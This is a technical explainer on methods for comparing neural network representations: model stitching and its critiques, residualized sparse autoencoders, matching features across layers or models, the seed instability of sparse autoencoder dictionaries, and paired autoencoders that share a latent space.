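Regression treats every part of the target layer's variance as equally worth predicting, even parts that the network never uses. Stitching uses the network itself as the judge. It joins the first part of one trained network, the sender, to the last part of another, the receiver:

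1. Choose a layer in each network and freeze all the weights of both.
2. Insert a small map s between them, so that the stitched network computes receiver_top(s(sender_bottom(x))).
3. Train s on the training images and leave everything else alone.
4. Measure the stitched network's error on test images and subtract the receiver's own error.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, call the result of step 4 the stitching penalty. Other researchers report relative accuracy, which is the stitched network's accuracy divided by the receiver's.

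For convolutional networks, s is normally a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same linear map at every position of the grid. It can mix channels but cannot move information across the image. If the two grids differ in size, *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* resizes the sender's grid before applying the map. For transformers, Bansal and colleagues apply the same linear map to each token separately.

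They prefer stitching to CKA for several reasons. Adding 1,000 neurons of random noise to a layer lowers its CKA with other layers, but a stitch can ignore the extra neurons. A penalty of 3 percentage points is also easier to interpret than the difference between a CKA of 0.8 and one of 0.9. And stitching has a direction, so it can show that one layer can replace another but not vice versa.

A drawback of stitching is that the result depends on the task. If a classifier reads C* and uses only s1, stitching A* into it does not lower its accuracy. If it uses only s4 and s5, the stitched network can do no better than guessing, even though the R² for predicting C* from A* is 0.98.

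A stitch could also succeed by learning the task itself. To check this, Bansal and colleagues used an untrained network as the sender and found a high penalty, especially at later layers. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) also uses a randomly initialised network to measure unwanted learning. When Bansal and colleagues retrained the receiver's layers too, the test could fail to distinguish a trained sender from an untrained one. The receiver therefore has to stay frozen.

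### Early results

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching layers, using AlexNet, an early convolutional network, as the receiver. AlexNet's own error on ImageNet was 43%. They tried three senders of similar design, one also trained on ImageNet, one on Places (a collection of scene photographs), and one on a mixture of both. The table gives the error of the stitched networks.

| Stitched at | ImageNet sender | Mixed sender | Places sender |
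|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| Convolution 2 | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| Convolution 3 | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| Convolution 4 | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| Convolution 5 | 50% | 52% | 65% |

Without a trained map, the error was above 99%, because the channels of separately trained networks are not in the same order. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that the first two layers are generic and largely interchangeable, while the fifth is more specific to the task.

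Bansal and colleagues applied the method to newer networks, including residual networks and a vision transformer. Two networks that differed only in their random starting weights could be stitched at every layer with a penalty of at most 3 points. Stitching self-supervised networks, which learn from unlabelled images, into supervised ones carried a penalty of at most 5 points. In one such comparison on CIFAR-10, the penalty never exceeded 3 points, although CKA between the same networks ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers.

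Bansal and colleagues also found that stitching in early layers from a better network could improve a weaker one. Early layers trained on 25,000 images raised the accuracy of a network trained on 10,000, and layers from a wide network improved a narrow one, but not the reverse. They saw this as support for an "Anna Karenina" scenario, in which all successful networks learn roughly the same internal representations and better networks learn better versions of them.

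### Training on the task or fitting the activations

There are two common ways to train the map. Task loss matching trains it through the frozen receiver so that the stitched network reproduces either the correct labels or the receiver's own outputs. Direct matching fits the map to the receiver's activations, usually by least squares, without using the later layers. This is the regression described above, except that the final test is the stitched network's accuracy.

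*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) compared direct matching with task-trained stitching on three convolutional designs, using pairs of networks that differed only in their starting weights. On ResNet-20, a small residual network, task-trained stitches came close to the receiver's accuracy at most layers. The worst stitch, after the first convolution, still reached 80% relative accuracy. Direct matching worked well at many layers but failed at several others.

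They then started from the least-squares map and continued training it on the task. The stitched network improved while R² fell. R² could only fall on the training data, because the least-squares map already maximized it, but the experiment shows that the best prediction of a layer's activations isn't the most useful one for the receiver. Small errors in a direction that the classifier relies on can matter more than large errors elsewhere. When they limited the map's rank to 4, 8 or 16, training it on the task also gave better accuracy than keeping the directions with the most variance.

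Training the map on the task also leaves it a lot of freedom. Csiszárik and colleagues stitched a network to itself, where a map that changes nothing works perfectly, and trained the map to lower the CKA between its output and the network's original activations while keeping accuracy. CKA fell below 0.7 and accuracy hardly changed, so the receiving layers still performed the task with activations whose geometry differed considerably from the original.

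### Stitching networks that use different cues

The main criticism rests on that freedom. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that in small residual networks, a late layer of the sender could often be stitched into a much earlier layer of the receiver with high accuracy. They suggested that the map was producing activations that differed from those the receiver expected but happened to give similar results.

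Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) tested this in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* by controlling which cue each network learned to use. They trained one network on handwritten digits with randomly coloured backgrounds, so it learned to classify by shape. They trained another on images whose background colour matched the class but whose digits were random, so it learned to classify by colour. On images where each digit had its own background colour, stitching the colour network into the shape network gave higher accuracy than the shape network alone, at every layer tested.

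This result may have arisen because the colour network's activations still carry shape information, which the stitch could use even though the network's own classifier does not. Smith and colleagues therefore trained and tested a stitch on plain coloured images with no digits. The receiver had been trained only on grey digits, which it classified with 99% accuracy. The stitched network classified the colours with 100% accuracy at every layer.

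They then removed the sender. They drew one random vector for each class, added noise to make many examples, and fed these through a stitch into a network trained on ImageNet. With the stitch placed before the third residual block, the stitched network reached 97% accuracy, and with the stitch at later points, it reached 100%. The receiver's accuracy on real ImageNet photographs was 76%.

Smith and colleagues think that clustering explains most of this. If a sender's activations form ten tight clusters with linearly independent centres, some linear map will send those centres to any ten points, including the points that represent the ten classes in the receiver. Finding that map requires only knowing which cluster corresponds to which class. Consistent with this, accuracy fell when they added more noise and the clusters began to overlap. They could also stitch a digit classifier to itself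 so that it labelled each digit as the next one up, such as a 7 as an 8, and this worked best at later layers.

Their results also weaken the claim that stitching can rank representations by quality. The colour network improved the shape network, but at some layers the shape network also improved the colour network. They can't each be better than the other, so some of the improvement must come from the trained map.

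### Answers to the criticism

Defenders of stitching fairly object that in the most striking experiments, the stitch learned a different task from the receiver's, whereas the standard method keeps the task fixed. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this and say they did it deliberately to rule out leaked information. Stitching also doesn't work with every input. Random clusters reached less than 5% accuracy when they entered the ImageNet network before its first or second block, and untrained senders do badly at late layers. A low penalty at an early layer, where classes are not yet well separated, is therefore better evidence of shared features than one just before the classifier.

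Another possible answer is that stitching measures whether a receiver can use a layer, and was never meant to compare features. This is consistent, but accepting it means giving up part of what researchers had concluded from stitching. Bansal and colleagues took low penalties between identically trained networks as a sign of "essentially equivalent internal representations", but the colour and shape networks show that low penalties don't establish this equivalence.

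Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, found that direct matching doesn't solve the problem, even though it trains the map to reproduce the receiver's real activations. They trained a sender on small photographs that each contained a pixel whose colour revealed the class. The sender relied on this pixel so heavily that it did little better than chance on ordinary photographs. They then stitched the sender into a normal network, using photographs with the pixel added. The similarity was high at deep layers whether they trained the map on the task or by direct matching.

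They address this by training the stitch on synthetic images. For each training image x, they start from random noise and adjust it until the resulting image x′ produces almost the same activations in the sender's layer as x does. They then train the stitch using the receiver's own response to x′ as the target, and test it on real images. If both networks rely on the same cues, the receiver should also respond to x′ much as it does to x, and the stitch learns a useful map. If the sender relies on only one pixel, x′ may match x in that pixel and nowhere else, so training on the receiver's response to x′ doesn't produce a useful map.

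With this method, similarity between the pixel-reading network and the normal one quickly fell to chance as the stitch moved deeper. It fell much less for two normal networks with different starting weights. The method fails if the targets are the correct labels, because the labels contain no information about how the receiver responds to x′. Athanasiadis and colleagues obtained similar results with other convolutional networks and with vision transformers.

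This is the best available answer to Smith and colleagues, but the synthetic images are unlike photographs. Two networks could therefore use the same features on every ordinary image and still score low because they respond differently to images that never occur. Athanasiadis and colleagues also note that there is no independent standard of functional similarity to check the scores against. In any version of the method, a stitch can fail either because no suitable map exists or because training didn't find it.

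Even a successful stitch yields only one map and one accuracy. It does not identify individual features, because the map can mix many of the sender's features to produce each neuron of the receiver. Csiszárik and colleagues found that direct matching failed once they forced 80–90% of the map's weights to zero, so the networks' neurons do not simply correspond one to one.

### Subtracting what an earlier layer predicts

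A linear map can also help to isolate what is new in a later layer. Autoencoders trained separately on several layers of a transformer spend many latents on information that the residual connections merely carry forward. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, remove the predictable part before training. Their residualized sparse autoencoder works as follows for an earlier layer h_1 and a later layer h_2:

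1. Fit an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) with ridge regression, so that h_2 ≈ A·h_1 + c.
2. Compute the remainder, r = h_2 − (A·h_1 + c).
3. Train a sparse autoencoder on r, after rescaling it to a standard size.
4. To rebuild the later layer, pass the rebuilt earlier layer through the map and add the rebuilt remainder: ĥ_2 = A·ĥ_1 + c + r̂.

When more than two layers are selected, each map predicts one selected layer from the previous one. Poduval and colleagues tested the method only on two language models, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-9B. In both, an affine map explained a large share of the later layer's variance. In Gemma, R² fell as the layers got farther apart.

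In Pythia, Poduval and colleagues used layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 and varied k, the number of active latents, from 40 to 320. The residualized autoencoders explained less of the original activations' variance (0.78–0.86) than ordinary ones (0.82–0.90), but their dictionaries contained fewer near-duplicate directions. They also preserved the model's behaviour better in one test, which replaced all four layers with reconstructions made from clean activations. The residualized version gave the lower prediction loss at every k. At k = 320 its loss was 2.40, compared with 2.26 for the untouched model.

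The harder test replaces the layers one after another in a single run, so that errors in early layers affect later ones. In Pythia, ordinary autoencoders did better at very low k, and residualized ones did better at k = 160 and 320. In Gemma, where k was always 160, residualizing cut the added loss roughly in half, from 1.6–2.4 to 0.7–1.1, depending on the spacing of the layers. Some of the advantage may arise because the residualized method rebuilds each later layer from the codes of all the earlier selected layers as well as its own.

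A simple classifier that read only five of these latents recovered labels such as a text's topic with 88% accuracy in Pythia at k = 40, compared with 85% for latents from ordinary autoencoders. But ordinary autoencoders were usually better for deleting a misleading attribute without harming the rest of the signal.

The remainder gives candidates for what the later layer adds, but it isn't a clean list of new features. In the example with colours and shapes, a third of the later layer's variance would remain after the subtraction, even though the earlier layer fully determines it. Subtraction can also distort a new feature. If "grass" in the earlier layer helps to predict "cow" in the later one, the autoencoder receives only the unpredicted part of "cow", which is larger for a cow on a beach than in a field.

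## Matching features that were extracted separately

Regression and stitching treat a layer as a whole, so neither produces a list of the features that two layers share. Matching does produce such a list. It divides each layer into units and then looks for pairs of units that behave alike. A unit can be a neuron, a latent of a sparse autoencoder or a cluster of activation vectors. The procedure has four steps:

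1. Extract a set of units from each layer, without using the other layer.
2. Compute a similarity for every pair that takes one unit from each layer. With n units per layer, this gives an n × n table.
3. Use the table to assign each unit a partner.
4. Keep the pairs whose similarity exceeds a threshold, and count all other units as unmatched.

### Correlation of activations and cosine of directions

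One way to measure similarity is to correlate the activations of two units. The researcher runs the same inputs through both layers and records the activations a_i and b_i of the two units on each input i. If ā and b̄ are their means, the correlation is

r = Σ_i (a_i − ā)(b_i − b̄) / √(Σ_i (a_i − ā)² · Σ_i (b_i − b̄)²)

The other common measure ignores the inputs and compares the decoder directions of two latents, d and e:

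cos(d, e) = d·e / (‖d‖ · ‖e‖)

Cosine similarity takes little compute because it needs only the weights, but it assumes that the axes of the two layers mean the same thing. They do if both autoencoders take the same layer as input, and they roughly do for two layers of one transformer because of the residual connections. For two separately trained networks, the cosine is meaningless, and it is undefined if the layers have different widths.

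The toy layers A = (s1, s2, s3) and B, which is A rotated by 45 degrees, show how matching features by cosine can fail. The direction of s2 is (0, 1, 0) in A and (−0.71, 0.71, 0) in B, while the direction of s1 in B is (0.71, 0.71, 0). The direction of s2 in A therefore has a cosine of 0.71 with both s1 and s2 in B. If the rotation were 90 degrees, s2 in A would have a cosine of 0 with s2 in B and 1 with s1 in B.

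Correlation gives the right answer in both cases, as long as the extraction has recovered the sources. A source has a correlation of 1 with itself and 0 with an independent source. Correlation also works for A* and C*, which share only the strong source s1, because it doesn't depend on scale. It matches s1 across the two layers and leaves the other two sources in each layer unmatched.

Correlation can mislead because it depends on the inputs. A latent that is active on 0.2% of inputs fires about twice in a sample of 1,024, and two unrelated latents correlate perfectly if each fires only once and on the same input. Different features also correlate if they always occur together in the test images. Vielhaben and colleagues give the example of a concept that represents a colour in a dataset where only dogs have that colour.

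### Best match and one-to-one assignment

The simplest way to assign partners is to give each unit the most similar unit in the other layer. Several units can then end up with the same partner. One-to-one assignment instead gives every unit a partner of its own and maximises the total similarity. The two methods differ for these similarities between units P1–P3 of one layer and Q1–Q3 of another:

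| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| P2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| P3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Best match pairs both P1 and P2 with Q1 and leaves Q2 unpaired. The best one-to-one assignment is P1–Q2, P2–Q1 and P3–Q3, with a total of 2.5. It gives P1 its second-best match because pairing P1 with Q1 would leave P2 with Q2 and lower the total to 2.1.

Three units allow only six one-to-one assignments, but ten units allow more than 3.6 million. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all. It turns each similarity s into a cost, 1 − s, then subtracts the smallest cost in each row from the whole row, and does the same for each column. This doesn't change which assignment is cheapest, because every assignment takes exactly one entry from each row and each column. The example becomes:

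| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| P2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| P3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |

No cost is negative, so an assignment that uses only zeros has the lowest possible total cost. The only such assignment here is P1–Q2, P2–Q1 and P3–Q3. If there were none, the algorithm would keep shifting costs between rows and columns until one appeared.

One-to-one assignment can also miss a good match. If the similarity of P1 and Q2 were 0.2 instead of 0.8, the best assignment would pair P2 with Q2 at 0.3, even though P2 and Q1 have a similarity of 0.8. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) suggest in *Convergent Learning* that one network might use six filters to represent faces and another five, which would leave one of the six with an almost unrelated partner.

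The choice seems to matter less for large dictionaries. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared autoencoders trained on the same layer of a language model and found that both methods matched almost the same latents, with an overlap of 0.978 (1 means the two sets are identical). They prefer best match because it takes much less computation.

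The threshold for counting two features as a match is a convention, often a cosine similarity of 0.7. This is far above chance, since two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero. But two features that just meet the threshold are still about 45 degrees apart, and one direction accounts for only 49% of the other's squared length.

### Early work on matching neurons

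Researchers first applied matching to neurons. Li and colleagues trained four AlexNet-like networks on ImageNet from different starting weights. They treated each channel of a convolutional layer as one neuron and correlated channels across all validation images and positions. In the first layer, best-match correlations ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3, so some filters had almost perfect counterparts while others had no close match. The average correlation was highest in the first convolutional layer and lowest in the fourth. Replacing correlation with mutual information, which also detects non-linear relationships, made little difference.

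Li and colleagues then predicted each neuron from a few neurons of the other network. They found that small groups of neurons often spanned the same subspace in both networks, but the individual neurons formed different bases for it. A neuron without a single match in the other network may therefore still respond to something that both networks encode. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) develops a theory of matching such groups, and treats two groups as equivalent if an affine map turns the activations of one into those of the other.

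Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023), in *Rosetta Neurons*, extended neuron matching to networks with different designs and tasks. They used five models that analyse images, including a supervised classifier, CLIP and self-supervised models, and three generative adversarial networks (GANs), which create images. Their method works as follows:

1. Generate 1,600 images with a GAN and run them through the other models.
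2. Record where in each image every neuron is active, and resize these activation maps to a common size.
3. Correlate each GAN neuron with each neuron of the other models, across images and positions.
4. Keep a pair only if each neuron is among the other's five best matches.
5. Link the pairs that share a GAN neuron, and group GAN neurons that respond alike.

This typically produced about 50 shared concepts, such as faces, hands, contours and colours. Because one of the models generates images, Dravid and colleagues could also produce new images that activate a chosen neuron. In one case, these images showed that the neuron responded to red rather than to hats. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives further examples for four sizes of an image generator and of a CLIP model.

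*Rosetta Neurons* shows that very different vision models have some neurons in common, but about 50 shared concepts is a small number for networks with thousands of neurons. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) points out that the method doesn't measure how similar two networks are overall or find the neurons that make them different. The mutual-neighbour rule also sets no minimum correlation, so two neurons can be each other's best match without being very similar.

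### Applying one layer's dictionary to another

A researcher can also compare two layers with a single dictionary, by training an autoencoder on one layer and using it to encode and decode the other layer's activations. The researcher then measures the R² of the reconstruction and checks which latents fire. Like cosine similarity, this method requires the layers to have the same width and a shared basis.

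If R² is low, the second layer may lack the dictionary's features or contain extra features that the dictionary doesn't cover. It may also contain the same features in different directions, or at a different scale, so that the encoder's learned offsets no longer fit. In the toy layers, suppose we apply A's dictionary to B and allow one active latent. When only s1 is present, the activation vector in B lies halfway between the dictionary's directions for s1 and s2. A single latent can reconstruct only half of that vector's squared length, even though the two layers have identical features.

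A high R² isn't conclusive either. With two active latents, the same dictionary rebuilds that vector perfectly by activating the latents for both s1 and s2, even though only s1 is present. A researcher should also check that each latent fires on the same inputs in both layers.

### SAE Match

In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2025) introduced SAE Match, which aligns the dictionaries of different layers without running any data through the model. They applied it to Gemma 2, a language model whose layers each already had a published autoencoder with about 16,000 latents. SAE Match pairs latents one-to-one to minimise the total squared difference between their weights. For the decoder, this is equivalent to maximising the sum of the dot products between paired directions, because every assignment uses each direction exactly once.

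Differences in scale complicate matching. In Gemma 2, activation vectors get longer with depth, while the decoder directions stay about the same length. These autoencoders use JumpReLU, which sets a latent to zero unless its score exceeds a learned threshold θ, and the thresholds grow with the activations. SAE Match therefore "folds" the thresholds into the weights by dividing each latent's encoder weights and offset by θ and multiplying its decoder direction by θ. The autoencoder's output stays the same, but the length of each decoder direction now reflects the scale of its layer.

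To check the matches, Balagansky and colleagues asked a language model whether descriptions of the paired latents meant the same thing. Folding improved the results. One good match paired latents for sports players and their statistics in layers 19 and 20. But before layer 10, almost no pairs had the same meaning. In later layers, similarity declined gradually as the layers got farther apart and remained substantial for about five layers.

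The poor results in early layers may be partly due to the autoencoders, whose average number of active latents went from 59 to 125 to 68 across three consecutive early layers. When Balagansky and colleagues chose autoencoders with more similar averages, the matched latents predicted the next layer better.

Balagansky and colleagues also tested whether matched latents could replace a layer of the model. They encoded the activations at one layer, reordered the code according to the assignment, and decoded it with the next layer's dictionary. From layer 10 on, skipping a layer in this way did little harm to the model's predictions. However, a baseline without matching did just as well. It decoded the code with the original layer's own dictionary and used the result as the next layer's activations. Neighbouring layers are so similar that the test can't show that the matching itself helped.

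### Concept-based comparisons of vision models

Cosine similarity isn't an option for different vision models, so Kondapaneni and colleagues use regression to connect them. They compare two models one object class at a time:

1. For each model, take the images that it assigns to the class, cut them into patches, and factorise the activations as A ≈ UW. The ten rows of W are concept directions, and U lists the strength of each concept in each patch.
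2. Pool the patches from both models and recompute the strengths.
3. Fit a sparse linear regression that predicts one model's concept strengths from the other model's activations.
4. Correlate the predicted strengths with the real ones, separately for each concept.

A test of the method used two small residual networks with a known difference. Both learned to classify birds, and some of the photographs contained a pink square. For the first network, the square appeared only on common eiders, in 70% of their photographs. For the second, it appeared at random on half of all the photographs, so it was useless for the task. The first network developed a concept for the pink square. The second network's activations did not predict that concept (the correlation was about zero), but they predicted two of the first network's other concepts well.

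Among models trained on ImageNet, most concepts had a similarity above 0.6, but some concepts that mattered to one model's decisions were hard to predict from another. For example, a ResNet-50 had a concept for hands lifting a barbell. The prediction from a small vision transformer was too high for weight plates and gym equipment, and too low for people. The researchers concluded that the transformer has no feature for hands lifting weights. The evidence shows only that a sparse linear map can't recover this concept from the layer they examined, so the information could still be there in a non-linear form.

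High scores also need careful interpretation. The regression can combine many neurons, so a concept can score well without having its own counterpart in the other model, as with "red" in the earlier example with colours and shapes.

Kondapaneni and colleagues tested whether the differences affect behaviour by replacing one concept's real strengths with the predicted ones, rebuilding the activations and running the classifier on them. Replacing a poorly predicted concept changed the classifier's output more, provided the concept was important to the decision. They also warn against judging a match by its top images, because two concepts can have the same most strongly activating images and be uncorrelated on the rest. They therefore inspect the patches where the prediction is much too high or too low.

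Vielhaben and colleagues match clusters of activation vectors instead of directions. Each patch i has a membership score P_i, between 0 and 1, for a cluster in one model, and a score Q_i for a cluster in the other. The distance between the two clusters is the average, over all pairs of patches i and j, of

| |P_i − P_j| − |Q_i − Q_j| |

The distance between two clusters is zero if both separate exactly the same pairs of patches, and computing it requires no shared basis. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the assignment with the smallest total distance. In the sixth layers of DINO (the predecessor of DINOv2) and MAE (a model trained to fill in missing parts of images), the close matches included blurriness and zebra stripes. A fog-like texture was among the concepts without a close match. Across all pairs of the four vision transformers in the study, early layers were more alike than late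 ones.

The distance isn't corrected for chance, which makes rare clusters look similar. If two unrelated clusters each contain 1% of the patches, each separates only about 2% of the pairs, so their distance can't exceed 0.04. The clustering also varies between runs. When Vielhaben and colleagues clustered the same late layer twice, the overall similarity between the two runs was only about 0.84 for most models, so a score of 0.84 between two different models wouldn't be evidence that they differ.

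### Dictionaries that change with the random seed

Sparse autoencoders have the same problem, which is the main objection to matching separately extracted features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Both had 32,768 latents and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so they differed only in their random starting weights.

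Paulo and Belrose matched the latents twice with the Hungarian algorithm, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents met this standard. For autoencoders with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a larger language model, the figure was 30%. The different-bases problem can't explain these results, because both autoencoders took their input from the same layer.

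Adding more seeds reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the latents in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight. Many unmatched latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its verbal explanation predicted its activity with a score of 0.87 out of 1. Its assigned partner in another autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.10. The overlap between autoencoders fell with larger dictionaries or more active latents, and rose with longer training.

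If 40% of the latents match between blocks 6 and 9 of a network, the other 60% may not reflect changed features, because two autoencoders trained on block 6 alone might agree no better. The comparison needs a baseline match rate from autoencoders trained on the same layer with different seeds. Only a match rate clearly below that baseline suggests a difference between the layers, and even then the baseline doesn't identify which unmatched latents reflect real differences.

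The objection also affects positive results. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that all the Gemma 2 autoencoders used in SAE Match had started from the same random seed, and they think the good matches probably depend on it. The shared seed may have led the autoencoders to similar solutions, although it didn't simply keep matching latents at the same position in each dictionary, since Balagansky and colleagues found large errors when they paired latents by position.

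Autoencoders trained on vision models also vary with the seed. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) trained TopK autoencoders on DINOv2 with different seeds and found an average cosine similarity of only 0.54 after Hungarian matching. This average isn't comparable to the 42% for Pythia, because it could mean that about half the latents match perfectly and the rest barely match, or that all of them match moderately well. *PhysSAE* (2026) uses the same measure on networks trained to solve physics equations, and treats about 0.35 as low consistency.

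### What the unstable latents have in common

Gerasimov and colleagues give a more hopeful interpretation. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent of one autoencoder reappeared in the others with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The average was about 75%. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figure, but the dictionaries were half the size and the test compared only decoder directions. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

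Removing the stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and the language model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable latents. The unstable ones fired less often and tended to respond to fragments of words or punctuation. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared, but the automatic explanations of latents could still score well. Stability is therefore worth checking in addition to interpretability scores.

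They also found that the unstable latents of different runs occupied similar subspaces, much as Li and colleagues had found for neurons. In a synthetic test, they created 100 features in 32 dimensions and confined 20 of them to a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 features in almost every run. Latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because each run divided the plane differently.

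This explains how two autoencoders can disagree about individual latents in a layer whose structure they both capture. But the plane in the synthetic test is far smaller than the subspace in GPT-2, where the unstable latents had an effective dimension of about 60% of the layer's width. Agreement on such a large subspace is weaker evidence of shared structure. Gerasimov and colleagues also acknowledge that their mechanism may not explain every unstable latent.

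### More stable dictionaries

One remedy is to change the type of autoencoder. In GPT-2, with dictionaries of 16,384 latents, Gerasimov and colleagues found the following:

| Type | Active latents | R² | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on code size | 62 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.86 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 10% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 0.88 | 72% | 3% |
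| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.88 | 62% | 3% |

Hierarchical TopK trains one dictionary to work with several different numbers of active latents. The older ReLU design is the most stable, as Paulo and Belrose also found, but it reconstructs the layer less accurately. Longer training doesn't eliminate instability in TopK, since the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

For vision models, Fel and colleagues propose archetypal autoencoders, which limit where the decoder directions can go. In an ordinary autoencoder, the directions can end up anywhere in activation space. An archetypal one builds each direction as a weighted average of real activations. To keep this manageable, Fel and colleagues first summarise the training data as 32,000 cluster centres. The dictionary is then

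D = WC + Λ

Each row of C is a fixed cluster centre. Each row of W contains non-negative weights that add up to 1. The correction Λ, which is limited in size, lets a direction move slightly away from the weighted average of the centres.

On DINOv2, this raised the average cosine between matched directions from 0.542 to 0.927 and hardly changed R² (89.3%, compared with 89.5% for TopK). Some of the gain may come from the starting point. In Fel and colleagues' pseudocode, each direction starts at a particular cluster centre, so runs that reuse the same centres start from the same dictionary. That would be a milder version of the shared seed in the Gemma 2 autoencoders.

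A dictionary can be stable without being correct, so Fel and colleagues also tested whether it recovered known objects. They made collages of four objects each, ran them through vision models, and checked whether a single latent could detect each object. On DINOv2, archetypal autoencoders averaged 94% accuracy, compared with 81% for TopK. This is better evidence than stability alone, though the collages were much simpler than ordinary photographs and the researchers set the number of latents to the number of objects.

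Gerasimov and colleagues instead combine several training runs. They pool the decoder directions, remove near-duplicates, and use the directions that reappear most often to initialise a new autoencoder, which they train briefly. The resulting dictionary had far fewer unstable latents than an ordinary one and almost the same R², but the method requires training several autoencoders first. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) proposes regularising the weights, which needs only one run.

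These remedies make a match rate easier to interpret, but Fel et al. and Gerasimov et al. tested them mainly by comparing runs on the same layer. Two layers can still divide the same information into features differently, even if each layer's dictionary is perfectly stable. Training both layers' dictionaries together avoids the matching step because each latent has a fixed counterpart.

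## Paired autoencoders with a shared latent space

A researcher can train both autoencoders together with a shared set of latents instead of matching two finished dictionaries. Each layer has its own encoder and decoder, but the codes have the same length, and latent 7 should represent the same feature whichever layer the code came from. The same images go through both networks, so each activation vector in one layer can be paired with the vector that the same image produces in the other.

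Let x_1 and x_2 be the two layers' activation vectors for the same image. The encoders turn them into the codes z_1 = E_1(x_1) and z_2 = E_2(x_2), and either decoder, D_1 or D_2, can take either code as input. D_1(z_1) and D_2(z_2) are self-reconstructions, while D_2(z_1) and D_1(z_2) are cross-reconstructions.

The layers need separate decoders because a feature can have a different direction in each layer, and a single decoder has only one direction per latent. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) found different directions even in CLIP, which learns to put images and texts into one space. Image and text features for concepts such as "baseball" and "policeman" were active on matching pairs but pointed in different directions. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) provides evidence for separate encoders too. It measured how well the latents'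 scores in one layer predict those in the next, and a single encoder shared by all layers did worse than the other methods on both R² and CKA.

The design is older than its use with sparse autoencoders. In 2014, Feng, Wang and Li proposed a "correspondence autoencoder", trained with the usual reconstruction loss plus a penalty on the distance between paired codes. Morzhakov (2018), in *Sets of autoencoders with shared latent spaces*, used cross-reconstruction instead. He trained 100 autoencoders on handwritten digits drawn on the faces of a cube, one for each orientation. Ordinary training steps alternated with cross-training steps, in which one autoencoder encoded a digit and another was trained to produce the same digit in its own orientation from that code. Afterwards, each autoencoder could decode codes from any of the others, even for a V-shaped sign that was not in the training data.

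### The four losses

A paired autoencoder can use four losses, each averaged over the images:

- Self-reconstruction: L_self = ‖x_1 − D_1(z_1)‖² + ‖x_2 − D_2(z_2)‖²
- Cross-reconstruction: L_cross = ‖x_2 − D_2(z_1)‖² + ‖x_1 − D_1(z_2)‖²
- Code agreement: L_agree = ‖z_1 − z_2‖²
- Cycle: L_cycle = ‖x_1 − D_1(E_2(D_2(z_1)))‖² + ‖x_2 − D_2(E_1(D_1(z_2)))‖²

Self-reconstruction makes each code keep the information in its own layer, but it doesn't connect the layers. With this loss alone, latent 7 could stand for fur in one layer and for sky in the other.

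Cross-reconstruction makes each layer's code useful for predicting the other layer. Code agreement, which Dhimoila and colleagues call concept consistency, makes the two encoders produce the same numbers for the same image.

If self-reconstruction is perfect, code agreement guarantees cross-reconstruction. When z_1 = z_2, decoding z_1 into layer 2 gives D_2(z_1) = D_2(z_2) = x_2. The converse holds if D_2 never maps two different codes to the same activation vector, because perfect cross-reconstruction only gives D_2(z_1) = x_2 = D_2(z_2). A sparse autoencoder has more latents than the layer has neurons, so its decoder maps many codes to the same vector. The converse can still hold if D_2 maps the codes that actually occur to different vectors.

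Dhimoila and colleagues describe how training without the code agreement loss can fail. Suppose both layers contain a strong feature, and early in training encoder 1 assigns it to latent 5 and encoder 2 assigns it to latent 9. The cross-reconstruction loss is then high, because decoder 2 has nothing useful at latent 5 and decoder 1 has nothing useful at latent 9. The quickest way to lower the loss is for each decoder to copy the feature's direction into the missing place. All four reconstructions are then good, but the encoders still use different latents for the feature. The sparsity rule doesn't correct this, because each encoder uses only one latent for the feature. Adding the code agreement loss directly penalizes the encoders for using different latents.

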